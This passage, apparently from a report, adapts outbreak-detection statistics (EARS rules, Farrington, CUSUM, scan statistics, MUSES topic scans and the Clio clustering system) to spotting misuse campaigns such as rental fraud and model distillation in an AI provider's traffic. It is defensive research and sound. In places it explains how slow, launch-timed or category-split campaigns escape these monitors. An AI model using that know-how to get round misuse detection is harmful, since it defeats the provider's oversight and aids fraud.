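This helps most when many categories have risen at once. A single campaign on a quiet day still has to reach 0.00002. With a seven-day baseline, that takes 36 conversations in the example category, but 20 would be enough if the provider knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, so improving the baseline could help more than improving the correction. The tolerated share of false alarms includes only alarms about counts that haven't really risen. A homework deadline produces a real rise, so an alarm about it is statistically correct, and far fewer than 90% of the alarms may turn out to be misuse.

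The provider could also watch fewer, broader categories, but a campaign is harder to detect in a broad category. Suppose again that sixty accounts ask for rental letters in a usual week and forty fraudsters join them. If the accounts act independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about 7.7, so the fraudsters raise the count by more than five standard deviations. In a category a hundred times as large, such as business letters in general, they raise it by only half a standard deviation.

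### Uneven days and uneven users

Suppose a work-related category has 100 conversations on each weekday and 40 on each weekend day. Any seven consecutive days then have a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 29, so C1's limit is 171. The count on a Wednesday could rise from 100 to 170 without an alarm. C1 can miss campaigns this way because it treats the regular weekly pattern as random variation.

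The CDC's BioSense system replaced C2 with a variant called W2, which keeps separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* describes a version that counts US federal holidays as weekend days. A model provider with customers in many countries would need a separate calendar for each country, or at least a separate baseline for each day of the week.

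Overdispersion has the opposite effect. If independent users produced the conversations in the worked example, the variance would equal the mean, so a mean of 11 would imply a standard deviation of 3.3. The standard deviation over the seven baseline days was only 2.16, probably by luck. With the larger figure, a count of 18 or more would occur on about 3% of ordinary days, so the alarm in the example is weak evidence. Real usage probably varies even more, because one person or script can start many conversations. If the variance is twice the mean, the three-standard-deviation limit rises to 25. Counting accounts instead of conversations would remove some of this extra variation, but not the part caused by many people reacting to the same news.

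Rare categories need a separate rule because C1 divides by the standard deviation, which is zero after seven days with no conversations. *R code for Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) and negative binomial cusum* replaces the zero with 0.2, so a single conversation is enough for an alarm. The weekend-adjusted version described above uses a minimum of 1, which raises the limit to three conversations. *Early Aberration Reporting System Ears Update Present And Future* (Rainisch and Hayashi, 2011) lists a minimum standard deviation and a longer baseline among the changes then under way at EARS. The English method raises no alarm unless at least five cases have occurred in four weeks. Such a minimum is sensible for most usage categories, but a provider would not want to wait for five requests about nerve gas.

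### Growth and product launches

When a service grows, most of its categories grow too, so the simplest correction is to watch each category's share of total traffic instead of its count. In 2011, EARS was adding a similar adjustment for total visits.

Adjusting for the number of tests can fail when testing changes suddenly. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version of the Farrington method for COVID-19 in 316 local authorities in England. This version at first adjusted for the number of tests. In March 2021 secondary schools began testing their pupils regularly, so the number of tests jumped and the share of positive results fell. About a week later testing dropped back, the positive share rose again, and more areas received a red rating. Because the change in testing had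 caused this rise, the team removed the adjustment and modelled case numbers alone.

A product launch could do the same to model traffic. Suppose a category normally has 100 of a service's 10,000 daily conversations, or 1%. A free trial for students doubles the total but adds only ten conversations to the category, so its share falls to 0.55%. When the trial ends, the share returns to 1%, and a detector that used the trial period as its baseline would report that the category's share had almost doubled. Comparing each category with others that have similar users should work better than comparing it with all traffic, but someone has to choose those categories.

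Short baselines have an advantage after a launch because they soon contain only post-launch counts, within a week in C1's case. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* similarly used EARS methods in Brazil because the pandemic had disrupted older counts, although it lengthened the baseline to 8 or 12 weeks. No baseline is much use during the launch itself, so a campaign that switches to the new model immediately, as MiniMax's did, would be hard to detect.

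### A slow rise becomes part of its own baseline

Suppose the seven counts in the worked example had come in rising order, from 8 to 14. The mean and standard deviation would be the same. If the next day brings 15 conversations, C1 is (15 − 11) / 2.16, or 1.85. If the count keeps rising by one a day, C1 stays at 1.85, even if the category eventually reaches a thousand conversations a day. A steeper steady rise gives the same C1, because the standard deviation increases in proportion. C2 stays at 2.78, close enough to 3 for a little random variation to set it off. C3 would be about 5.3 and raise an alarm every day.

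In simulations by Fricker and colleagues, C1 missed a greater share of long outbreaks than short ones among the largest outbreaks, because outbreak days had entered its baseline. Muscatello and colleagues report that the new system in Sydney did not identify two known outbreaks that had begun before the 2003 Rugby World Cup, because it had too little baseline data. An AI provider that starts monitoring today has the same problem with any misuse campaign already in its traffic.

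A longer gap between the baseline and the present helps, but it makes predictions less accurate. Simms and colleagues ended their baseline 15 days before the current date. Their predictions were typically off by about 40 cases for the first day after the baseline and 103 for the fourteenth, compared with an average of 216 cases a day per area. With errors that large, the limit has to be set high, so the system misses small excesses.

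A trend term can also hide a slow campaign, because a regression that fits a trend to each category separately will treat any steady rise as normal growth. Estimating growth from comparable categories avoids this unless the campaign is large enough to affect them too. The provider could instead compare today's count with a fixed period in the past, which the campaign's operator cannot alter by adding accounts slowly, but this would also raise alarms about legitimate changes in how people use the model.

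### How the methods compare in simulations

Researchers usually test these methods by adding simulated outbreaks to a series of counts, so that they know when an alarm is correct. Hutwagner and colleagues generated 56,000 series of six years each. C1 detected 60% of the outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%, and they concluded that methods with a one-week baseline did about as well as two that needed five years of data. But the detection rates are hard to compare because each method used its own alarm limit and so had a different false-alarm rate.

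Fricker and colleagues removed this difference by adjusting each method's limit until the method gave one false signal per 100 days on average. For C1, that limit ranged from 2.7 to 8.2 standard deviations depending on the data, so a fixed limit of 3 would have produced very different false-alarm rates. In one set of simulations, with about 90 cases a day, outbreaks peaked at 22.5 extra cases and lasted up to 15 days. C1 and C2 detected between 25% and 35% of these outbreaks. A CUSUM with an eight-week baseline detected nearly 80% of the longest ones, although C1 and C2 were sometimes a day or two earlier when they detected an outbreak. With only a seven-day baseline, the CUSUM did no better than the EARS rules. A method that judged each day separately against an eight-week baseline also missed more outbreaks than the eight-week CUSUM, so both the longer baseline and the running total improved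 detection.

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) is the broadest comparison. It tested 21 algorithms on 231,000 simulated weekly series that vary in trend, seasonality and scatter. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | False-alarm rate per series per week | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that fell in outbreak weeks |
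|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington, revised | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Farrington, original | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 25.1% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 24.7% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 9.5% |

Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no method was good enough to monitor a large system reliably. The figures in the last column are also better than a provider should expect, because 6.2% of the weeks in their data were part of an outbreak, probably a far larger share than new campaigns would take up in a provider's data.

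The two studies set up the CUSUM differently, which may explain why its poor result seems to contradict Fricker and colleagues. Bédubourg and Le Strat mostly used a software package's default settings, and they warn that performance depends on those settings. Fricker and colleagues tuned the limit to each kind of data. A provider with 5,000 categories could not tune each one by hand, but it could automate the tuning.

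*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) is the study of daily counts that most closely matches a provider's situation. It simulated 16 kinds of series, chosen to represent more than 12,000 that England's health agency monitored daily, and added outbreaks of four sizes. Farrington Flexible had a false-alarm rate of 1.9% per series per day. RAMMIE, an English regression method that adjusts for weekdays, months and public holidays, had a rate of 4.7% but typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. Across 12,000 series, these rates would mean roughly 230 and 560 false alarms a day, though the agency assesses its alarms further and acts on a smaller number of them. Farrington Flexible was slower partly because of the test's design. It is a weekly method, so the study applied it to seven-day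 totals, which dilute a sudden jump.

Results also depend on how large the added outbreaks are and how irregular the background counts are. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (2017), Mathes, Lall and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to New York City's syndromic data and held the false-alarm rate at 5%. The best of the six methods that track counts over time detected 19% of the outbreaks.

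## How do scan statistics find a cluster of unknown place and size?

Aberration detection methods such as C1 monitor a count defined in advance, like all the diarrhoea cases in a city. If an outbreak starts in three neighbourhoods, the citywide count may hardly change. Running C1 on every possible group of neighbourhoods would produce false alarms every day, because there are thousands of overlapping groups and some would exceed their limits by chance. A scan statistic searches all the groups together and picks out the most unusual excess. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large excess anywhere in the search.

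New York City's health department has used one version of the scan statistic daily since November 2003. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues designed it for emergency-room data, where nobody knows how many people each hospital serves, so it needs only the date and place of each case (*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, 2005).

### Searching with cylinders

The scan searches for clusters inside cylinders, each with a circle on the city map as its base and a number of days as its height. In New York, the scan draws circles around 446 points, widens each from a single zip code to a radius of 5 km, and tries heights from one to seven days. Every cylinder includes the latest day because the department wants to find ongoing outbreaks. Short cylinders can catch a sudden jump, and tall ones can catch a slow rise by combining several days.

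The scan calculates an expected count for each area and day from the last 30 days of cases:

expected count = area's total × day's total / total of all cases

If an area has 2% of the month's cases, its expected count for each day is 2% of that day's cases. The expected count for a cylinder is the sum over its areas and days. A hospital therefore doesn't raise an alarm just by being busy, and neither does a day when cases rise across the whole city. Kulldorff and colleagues also tried a simpler expected count, the same area's count a week earlier. This gave at least one "statistically significant" cluster on every day of the year, because the scan treated the earlier count as exact when it also varies by chance.

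Each cylinder with more cases than expected then gets a score. With c cases in the cylinder, μ expected and C cases in total, the score is:

score = c × ln(c / μ) + (C − c) × ln((C − c) / (C − μ))

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the counts are if the cylinder has its own higher rate with how probable they are if it doesn't. When C is much larger than c, the second term is close to μ − c. New York's strongest signal by home address had 63 cases against 34.7 expected, so its score was about 63 × ln(63 / 34.7) + 34.7 − 63, or 9.3. Another signal had 10 cases against 2.3 expected. Its ratio of observed to expected cases was more than twice as high, but its score was only about 7, because small counts vary more by chance.

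### Shuffling the dates

Some cylinder always has the highest score, even when nothing is happening. To find out how high that score gets by chance, the scan keeps the list of places and the list of dates but shuffles which date belongs to which case. Each area and each day keeps its total, while any local surge disappears. The scan searches the shuffled data in exactly the same way and records the highest score. After many shuffles, it ranks the real score among the shuffled ones:

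p = rank of the real score / (number of shuffles + 1)

For the New York test, Kulldorff and colleagues used 9,999 shuffles. The signal with 63 cases had a p-value of about 0.0005, meaning its score ranked fifth out of 10,000. If somebody had chosen that cylinder beforehand, the probability of 63 or more cases in it would have been about 1 in 100,000. The p-value is about fifty times as large because the scan also tested many other cylinders.

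Dividing one by the p-value gives a recurrence interval. For a daily scan, a p-value of 0.0005 means that chance would produce a signal this strong about once in 2,000 days, or 5.5 years. The usual scientific limit of 0.05 would give a false alarm every 20 days on average. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), a guide for health departments, recommends an alarm limit of 100 days. It classes a cluster as weak if the interval is below one year, moderate if below five years and strong if below 100 years.

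The recurrence interval applies to one scan, so false alarms still add up if a provider scans thousands of usage categories separately. Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008) showed that recurrence intervals also leave out some important aspects of performance. One likely problem is that false alarms tend to come in runs, because consecutive daily scans share most of their data. Two systems with the same interval could therefore lead to very different numbers of separate investigations.

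### The New York test

Kulldorff and colleagues replayed a year of diarrhoea visits, from November 2001 to November 2002, giving the scan only the data available at the end of each day. They ran it once by home address and once by hospital, with the signal threshold set so that they expected one false alarm a year from each analysis. They got two signals by address and six by hospital.

They report that four of the five strongest signals were probably local precursors of citywide outbreaks. These include an influenza signal from the first month of daily use in 2003.

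| Signal | Chance would produce it once in | Citywide outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2002, 17 zip codes | 5.5 years | Rotavirus; the sharp rise began the next day |
| 11 January 2002, one hospital | 3.9 years | None known |
| 2 November 2002, three hospitals | 3.4 years | Norovirus; the rise followed immediately |
| 21 November 2001, northern Bronx | 3.4 years | Norovirus; it had begun shortly before |
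| 28 November 2003, Bronx and Manhattan | 2.7 years | Influenza; the rise had begun 12 days before |

The last two signals came after the outbreaks had started, so "precursor" describes them only loosely. Even the February signal would have reached analysts on the morning of 10 February, the day the citywide rise began. It could still have been useful, because the rise lasted until 20 March. But each outbreak lasted about six weeks, so some false alarms would coincide with one by chance.

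The scan also missed several institutional outbreaks that the health department knew about from other reports. In one, the sick schoolchildren had gone to a hospital outside the system, which covered 38 of the city's 66 emergency departments. In others, people had not gone to an emergency department.

### Missing hospital data

The team's first scan produced several highly significant signals that came from missing data. If a hospital's records are missing for part of the month, its total is too low, which makes its expected count too low, and an ordinary day there then looks like an outbreak.

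The team fixed this by deleting more data. If a hospital had sent nothing for the past week, they removed it from the analysis. If it had gaps earlier in the month, they removed those days for every hospital. If it had missed only a Monday in the past week, they removed all its earlier Mondays. This last rule works because the New York scan handles each weekday separately, shuffling Monday cases only among Mondays, to allow for areas with their own weekly pattern.

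A model provider would have the same problem if the logs from one region arrived late or a software update changed how it recorded payment types. New York now also scans for unusually low counts to find laboratories that have stopped reporting.

### What could replace the map

The scan needs only a group and a date for each event, and a rule for which groups belong together, so the groups don't have to be places. Levin-Rector and colleagues describe replacing places with *Salmonella* serotypes, the subtypes that laboratories distinguish, to find a subtype that is increasing faster than the others. *Biochemical Phenotypes to Discriminate Microbial Subpopulations and Improve Outbreak Detection* lists earlier scans that used hospital wards or patterns of drug resistance.

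Sign-up dates are the easiest substitute for location because they are ordered. The scan can try every run of consecutive dates, which suits a campaign whose operators opened their accounts in batches. Network addresses form a hierarchy, from small blocks up to companies and countries. Payment types, languages and applications have no natural order, so the scan must either test each one separately or combine them some other way.

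Similarity in meaning is the closest substitute for a map. A language model can turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. A "circle" is then all the requests within a certain distance of some example, such as a landlord's letter about a deposit. This grouping still works if the operators have removed the network, payment and device links that Khilar says providers check first.

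A hierarchy of categories can also help when a campaign is too small to notice in a broad category and nobody knows which narrow one to watch. Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025), in *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*, scanned the family tree of COVID-19 variants in New York, testing each branch with all its descendants. In June 2023, their scan flagged the variant EG.5.1, with 11 cases against 2.5 expected, seven weeks before the World Health Organization designated it a variant of interest. However, EG.5.1 was one of six variants on that week's list, and three of the others had stronger signals. A provider could scan a similar tree of usage categories, such as one that leads from writing to business letters to rental letters.

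A tree-based scan can only find clusters that the tree's labels distinguish. In 2022, a group of variants circulated in New York for over a month before the naming software was updated to recognise them, and the scan detected them only after the update. Scanning the text itself, without fixed categories, is one way to avoid this problem.

A safety team that scans separately by sign-up date, region, payment type, language, application and meaning should expect about six times as many false alarms as from one scan.

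### A worked example

Suppose that each day a provider counts the accounts that ask for a rental letter and groups them by when they were opened. The numbers below are invented.

| Accounts opened in | First 27 days | Day 28 | Day 29 | Day 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | 107 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| First half of 2025 | 73 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Second half of 2025 | 54 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
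| January 2026 | 21 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 40 |
| Total | 255 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 300 |

The overall daily count has risen from about 9 to 15. If its standard deviation is normally 3, C1 raises an alarm only when the count exceeds 18, so it does not flag this increase.

The January accounts make up 40 of the 300, so the formula gives an expected count of 40 × 15 / 300, or 2, for each of the last three days. That is 6 in total, but the actual count was 19. The score is 19 × ln(19 / 6) + 281 × ln(281 / 294), which is 9.2. The score is 3.8 for the last day alone and 7.7 for the last two. Adding the accounts from the second half of 2025 lowers the three-day score to 2.9. The scan therefore reports the January accounts over three days, although neither the accounts nor the number of days was specified in advance. With a table this small, hardly any shuffled version would reach 9.2.

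As with C1, the baseline includes the campaign's own traffic, which raises the expected count. The January accounts had 8.2% of the traffic in the first 27 days, and using that share would have given an expected count of 3.7 instead of 6. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) reports the same effect in a simpler scan of email networks, where the score for a phishing campaign fell from 10 on the first day to 2 by the fifth. The permutation scan cannot detect a campaign that has kept the same share of traffic for the whole 30 days.

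Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend removing major past outbreaks from the baseline, and a provider could similarly remove traffic from campaigns it has already banned.

### Groups with no natural neighbours

Suppose the fraudsters use several applications that other companies have built on the model. Applications have no natural order, so any combination of them could be the affected group. With 5 applications there are 31 combinations, and with 97 there are more than 10²⁸.

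*Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives a way to search every combination of groups. The method divides each group's count by its baseline and sorts the groups from the highest ratio to the lowest. The best combination always consists of some number of groups from the top of the list. If a combination included a group with a ratio of 1.5 but left out one with a ratio of 2, either dropping the first or adding the second would score at least as well. Neill proved this for many common scores, including the short form c × ln(c / μ) + μ − c.

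In this invented example, the last column gives the score for an application together with all those above it.

| Application | Requests | Baseline | Ratio | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| E | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The best combination is A and B, and the search needed only five calculations. On emergency-room data from 97 zip codes around Pittsburgh, Neill's method took about 0.04 seconds per day of data. Checking every combination would have taken more than 10²⁰ years.

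Searching every combination makes false alarms worse, however, because the scan can combine all the groups that happen to be above their baselines that day. With 100 groups of equal size and fairly large counts, the best combination would typically score about 20 by chance, more than twice the score of New York's strongest signal by home address. A small campaign would be hard to distinguish from chance at that level.

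Neill's tests show this drawback. He added 2,000 simulated outbreaks to the Pittsburgh data and allowed each method one false alarm a month. Searching circles detected 79.3% of the outbreaks and took 9.4 days on average, with a missed outbreak counted as 14 days. Searching all combinations detected only 70.8% and took 10.3 days. The best results came from a compromise that grouped each zip code with its nearest neighbours and searched every combination within that group. With groups of ten zip codes, it detected over 90% of the outbreaks and took 7.6 days on average. Neill chose the size of ten using the same outbreaks, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but every size he tried from 5 to 45 detected outbreaks faster than circles did.

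For model traffic, this suggests defining neighbourhoods by closeness in meaning and then searching for combinations of accounts within each. Among accounts that all write rental letters, the scan could pick out those with an unusual increase and leave out the ordinary landlords. *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Neill and Kumar, 2013) extended the approach to also identify the characteristics of the affected people. A provider might use this to learn that an increase came mainly from new accounts writing in Dutch.

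### When shares change for innocent reasons

The permutation scan assumes that each group's share of the traffic stays the same unless something unusual happens. This is reasonable for neighbourhoods over a month, because few people move house, but much less so for customers of an AI service.

Suppose a usage category gets 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them from Germany. A German company then connects its customer-service software and adds 50 requests a day. For the first week, the formula gives an expected count of 448 German requests, but the actual count is 700. This one legitimate customer has produced a score of about 61, more than six times that of New York's strongest signal by home address.

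Something similar happened in WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports massive spikes in users and conversations after September 2024, and a large increase in templated requests that looked like API use. Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half, but the remaining activity was still so unusual that the study used only data from before the spikes.

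A product launch also changes the shares unless it raises every group's traffic in proportion. A model with better Polish, for example, would attract more Polish speakers. The provider at least knows its launch dates. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) describes a monitor for posts on a ChatGPT forum that takes such dates into account.

Losing a customer can also cause false alarms. Levin-Rector and colleagues note that a cluster may appear in one area because cases have suddenly fallen everywhere else. If a provider bans a reseller that sent half the requests in a category, every other group's share of that category immediately doubles.

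One remedy is to restart the baseline after the change. When a new COVID-19 variant quickly took over in New York, Greene and colleagues began their study period only after its share had stabilised, so that its rise would not obscure newer variants. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend a study period at least three times as long as the longest cluster in the search, so a provider would have to wait three weeks after a change before scanning for seven-day clusters again. A provider that changes its models every month or two would spend much of the year waiting.

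The provider could instead calculate expected counts and shuffle dates separately within each model version, as New York does within each weekday. A new model's users could then differ from the old model's without raising an alarm. The scan would still miss a campaign that had used the new model steadily since the model's launch, because the campaign's share of that model's traffic would never have changed.

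Shuffling also treats each event as independent. If one child with norovirus infects a whole family, the scan may mistake a single household for a community outbreak, so New York keeps only one case per household for such diseases. Counting accounts instead of requests would help a provider in the same way, but it would not remove benign coordination. Shuffled data contain none of that coordination, so Khilar sets alarm limits from whole past weeks. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measured the problem in real chat traffic. It scanned 5,528 groups, and harmless control groups passed a limit of p < 0.002 at 2.3 times the expected rate.

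## How can a system notice something for which it has no category?

Aberration detection and most scan statistics count events in categories that somebody defined beforehand, which is why New York's tree-based scan at first missed a group of COVID-19 variants. Laboratory tests have the same limitation. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that they can identify the diseases that doctors know and test for, but not emerging ones.

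Epidemiologists and AI companies have worked on this problem separately. Epidemiologists developed pre-syndromic surveillance, which searches free text for new kinds of events without sorting cases into predefined categories. Anthropic built Clio, which groups conversations by meaning and lets analysts explore the groups.

### How categories hide new events

A health department's software sorts each emergency-room complaint into a syndrome, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this sorting can hide an unfamiliar event. The software may put the cases in a category full of common illnesses, where they are harder to notice, or split them among several categories. In March 2018, more than 90 people in five US states went to emergency rooms with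 unexplained bleeding, which investigators eventually traced to synthetic marijuana laced with rat poison. Nosebleeds, bruises and blood in the urine could easily end up in three different categories.

The forty rental fraudsters, who hardly change the count of business letters, would stand out even more in a category narrower than rental letters. Suppose that five of the sixty accounts that usually ask for rental letters belong to honest landlords who mention living abroad. The scan score, c × ln(c / μ) + μ − c, is then:

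| Category | Accounts expected | Accounts this week | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business letters | 6,000 | 6,040 | 0.1 |
| Rental letters | 60 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Rental letters from an owner abroad | 5 | 45 | 58.9 |

For comparison, New York's strongest diarrhoea signal by home address scored 9.3. The campaign can't be seen among business letters, though it stands out clearly in the narrowest category. A provider would have that narrow category only if somebody had already thought of this fraud.

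Splitting the forty accounts across categories makes them just as hard to detect. If a classifier spreads them evenly over eight categories with sixty ordinary accounts each, every category gains five accounts and gets a score of 0.2. An analyst who guessed the right eight categories and added them up would still get a score of only 1.6, because the total would include 480 ordinary accounts.

People can add a category once they know what to look for. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, the city's epidemiologists read through emergency-room records, noticed more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen", and created a "needs medication" syndrome. But they had a reason to look because of the hurricane, and there may be no similar event to prompt a search for a new kind of fraud.

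A computer can do part of this work by comparing how often each word appears now with how often it appeared in the past. Nobles and colleagues report that such keyword methods are impractical for daily use because they often flag misspellings and unusual abbreviations. They also miss meaningful combinations of words. "Deposit" and "abroad" are both common in requests to a chatbot, so forty more accounts using them would not change either count much. The two words are more informative when they appear together in a landlord's letter.

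### Learning new categories from the text

Nobles and colleagues developed Multidimensional Semantic Scan (MUSES) to learn categories from the complaints themselves. It first uses latent Dirichlet allocation to learn 25 "static" topics from past records. Each topic is a set of word probabilities, so one might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". Latent Dirichlet allocation treats each complaint as a mixture of topics and looks for topics that explain which words tend to appear together.

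Every hour, MUSES then learns 25 "emerging" topics from the last three hours of complaints. It keeps the static topics fixed and repeatedly assigns each word to a topic at random, with these odds:

probability of a topic ∝ (word's probability in that topic) × (topic's share of the complaint)

Suppose "tinnitus" has a probability of 0.0001 in a static topic about ear problems and 0.05 in an emerging topic. If the two topics have equal shares of a complaint, the algorithm is 500 times as likely to assign the word to the emerging topic. After each assignment it updates the emerging topics and the complaint's mixture, and it repeats this until they settle. The static topics account for familiar words in familiar combinations, so the emerging topics capture what is new. Each complaint then counts towards the topic with the largest share of it.

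The last step is a scan statistic, in which MUSES searches every combination of an emerging topic, a period of one to three hours, one hospital or all of them, a range of ages, and one sex or both. It scores each combination with the formula used above and tests the highest score against randomised data. The expected count comes from the previous 28 days, adjusted for the time of day. The software calculates it by sorting complaints that nurses typed before the topic existed into that topic, so a new topic has a baseline immediately.

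Two clusters from 2020 show why a precise category helps. In June, nine patients with ringing in both ears came to one New York hospital within an hour, a cluster that scored 38. In March, 29 patients with complaints such as cough and fever came to another hospital within four hours, a cluster that scored 37. The scoring formula implies that the first hospital would normally have expected about 0.05 such patients and the second about 3.3, so nine cases of a rare complaint scored about as high as 29 cases of a common one.

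### The blinded test in New York

Nobles and colleagues tested MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York City hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They compared it with a keyword method that used the same scan statistic, so any difference came from scanning topics instead of single words. City health officials rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, mixed together so that the officials didn't know which method had found each one.

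The officials judged 320 of the MUSES clusters to be meaningful collections of cases, compared with 246 from the keyword method. To find 100 meaningful clusters, they would need to read 159 from MUSES or 225 from the keyword method.

A meaningful cluster was not necessarily useful, however. Among the 200 highest-scoring MUSES clusters, the officials rated only 26 as highly relevant to public health, compared with 17 for the keyword method. They rated another 102 as meaningful but of little interest, including 28 groups of car accidents and 8 of drunkenness, and the remaining 72 as not meaningful. For a safety team, the equivalent of a car accident would be a real increase in requests about a popular new film.

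The test measured how useful the clusters were, but it couldn't measure what share of events MUSES detected, because nobody had a complete list of the events in those years. It also compared MUSES with another pre-syndromic method, so it doesn't show how many of the 26 highly relevant clusters the city's ordinary syndromic surveillance would have missed.

### Feedback from health officials

Because of the car accidents, Nobles and colleagues added a way for officials to give feedback. In the new version, officials mark a cluster's topic as "to monitor" or "to ignore", and MUSES adds it to the fixed topics. The scan searches monitored topics along with the emerging ones but skips ignored topics, so MUSES can assign a new group of car accidents to an ignored topic and not show it to officials.

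A second blinded test used 3.5 million records from January to September 2016 to compare the versions with and without feedback. Officials rated each version's five highest-scoring clusters for each day, and the feedback version updated its topics every two weeks.

| Clusters shown to officials | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 32 | 49 |
| Similar to one already marked "to monitor" | 8 | 18 |
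| Similar to one already marked "to ignore" | 78 | 3 |

The extra relevant clusters were mostly kinds of events that officials already knew about. Of the 49 relevant clusters found with feedback, 18 came from monitored topics, such as smoke inhalation and carbon monoxide exposure, and 31 came from emerging topics. The version without feedback found 32, all from emerging topics. Feedback therefore increased the variety of relevant clusters found through emerging topics, from 18 types of event to 24, but not their number. The additional types included lead paint exposure, in four children and an adult, and synthetic marijuana use, reported by six patients.

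Even with feedback, the positive predictive value was low. Fewer than 4% of the about 1,330 clusters (five a day over 19 two-week periods) were highly relevant. That may be acceptable for a department that can review the clusters in a few minutes a day, but it would be less acceptable if every cluster required investigating dozens of accounts.

Ignored topics are riskier for an AI provider than for a health department. If a safety team marks clusters of homework questions as innocent, a company that distils a model by asking it thousands of similar questions may go unnoticed. A provider could reduce this risk by still counting the conversations in each ignored topic and raising an alarm only when a topic grows far beyond its usual size.

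### New events described in ordinary words

MUSES works best when a new event brings new words. If patients describe it in common words, MUSES may assign the cases to its static topics before the scan can detect them. Nobles and colleagues expected this with COVID-19, whose usual symptoms resemble those of flu, so they also scanned the static topics when they reran MUSES on New York's records from March to June 2020.

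The precaution proved almost unnecessary. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to COVID-19, and 32 of the 33 came from emerging topics. Only 10 of the 29 clusters between 18 March and 5 April explicitly mentioned the disease. Once a hospital had dozens of patients with cough and fever, MUSES formed new topics that fitted those complaints better than the old ones. Nobles and colleagues still expect the system to be less able to detect small outbreaks with common symptoms.

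The rerun is not evidence of early warning, because the earliest cluster on the list dates from 17 March and the city had confirmed its first case on 1 March. In that cluster, 42 patients at one hospital complained of smoke inhalation or coughing. Weaker clusters may have appeared sooner, since the list contains only the strongest.

The forty rental fraudsters resemble a small outbreak with common symptoms. Their letters contain no unusual words and are too few to make MUSES form a new topic around "landlord" and "deposit". The distillation campaigns would be much easier to find this way because thousands of accounts sent the same unusual instruction.

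If hospitals use different terms for the same illness, MUSES may divide the cases among several emerging topics and detect none of them. An AI provider could miss fraudsters who write in French, Dutch and Polish for the same reason, unless it first translated or summarised their requests.

Clusters near the alarm limit also depend partly on chance, because the topic learning is random. When Nobles and colleagues reran MUSES on 90% of the records from March and April 2020, 22 of the top 30 clusters matched the original list.

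### How Clio groups conversations

In Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, Anthropic staff describe a system that uses a language model to prepare conversations for clustering. It works on a sample of traffic, in five steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. A fraudster's request might become "write a message from a landlord to a prospective tenant". Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
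2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k clusters. It picks k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. In practice, k can be many thousands.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The clusters are arranged into a hierarchy, from broad groups such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

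Analysts then explore the clusters as a map or a tree. They can colour them by size, growth rate or safety score, and see how a cluster has changed over time.

The question in the first step determines which similarities Clio can find. If the question is about the topic, the summary of a rental letter may leave out that the owner is abroad, and the fraudsters will look like other landlords. A question about the user's style of prompting would produce different clusters from the same conversations. Clio is also instructed to omit private information, which removes some detail.

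Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, most of it for the summaries. At that price, 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000, so a large provider could afford to run such a system on much more than a small sample.

### How accurate are the clusters?

To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the subject labels, then assigned each cluster to one of 20 broad categories. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

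On a second set, about the kind of material a safety team cares about most, such as illegal drugs and dangerous home surgery, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the model's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse. Some of the 18 categories also overlapped, which may have contributed to the drop.

The 94% figure does not measure how well Clio finds something new, because the researchers gave it the 20 correct categories for the final step. The categories were also large, averaging almost a thousand conversations each. A test of discovery would hide a few dozen conversations on an unlisted subject among thousands of others and check whether they formed their own cluster with a recognisable title.

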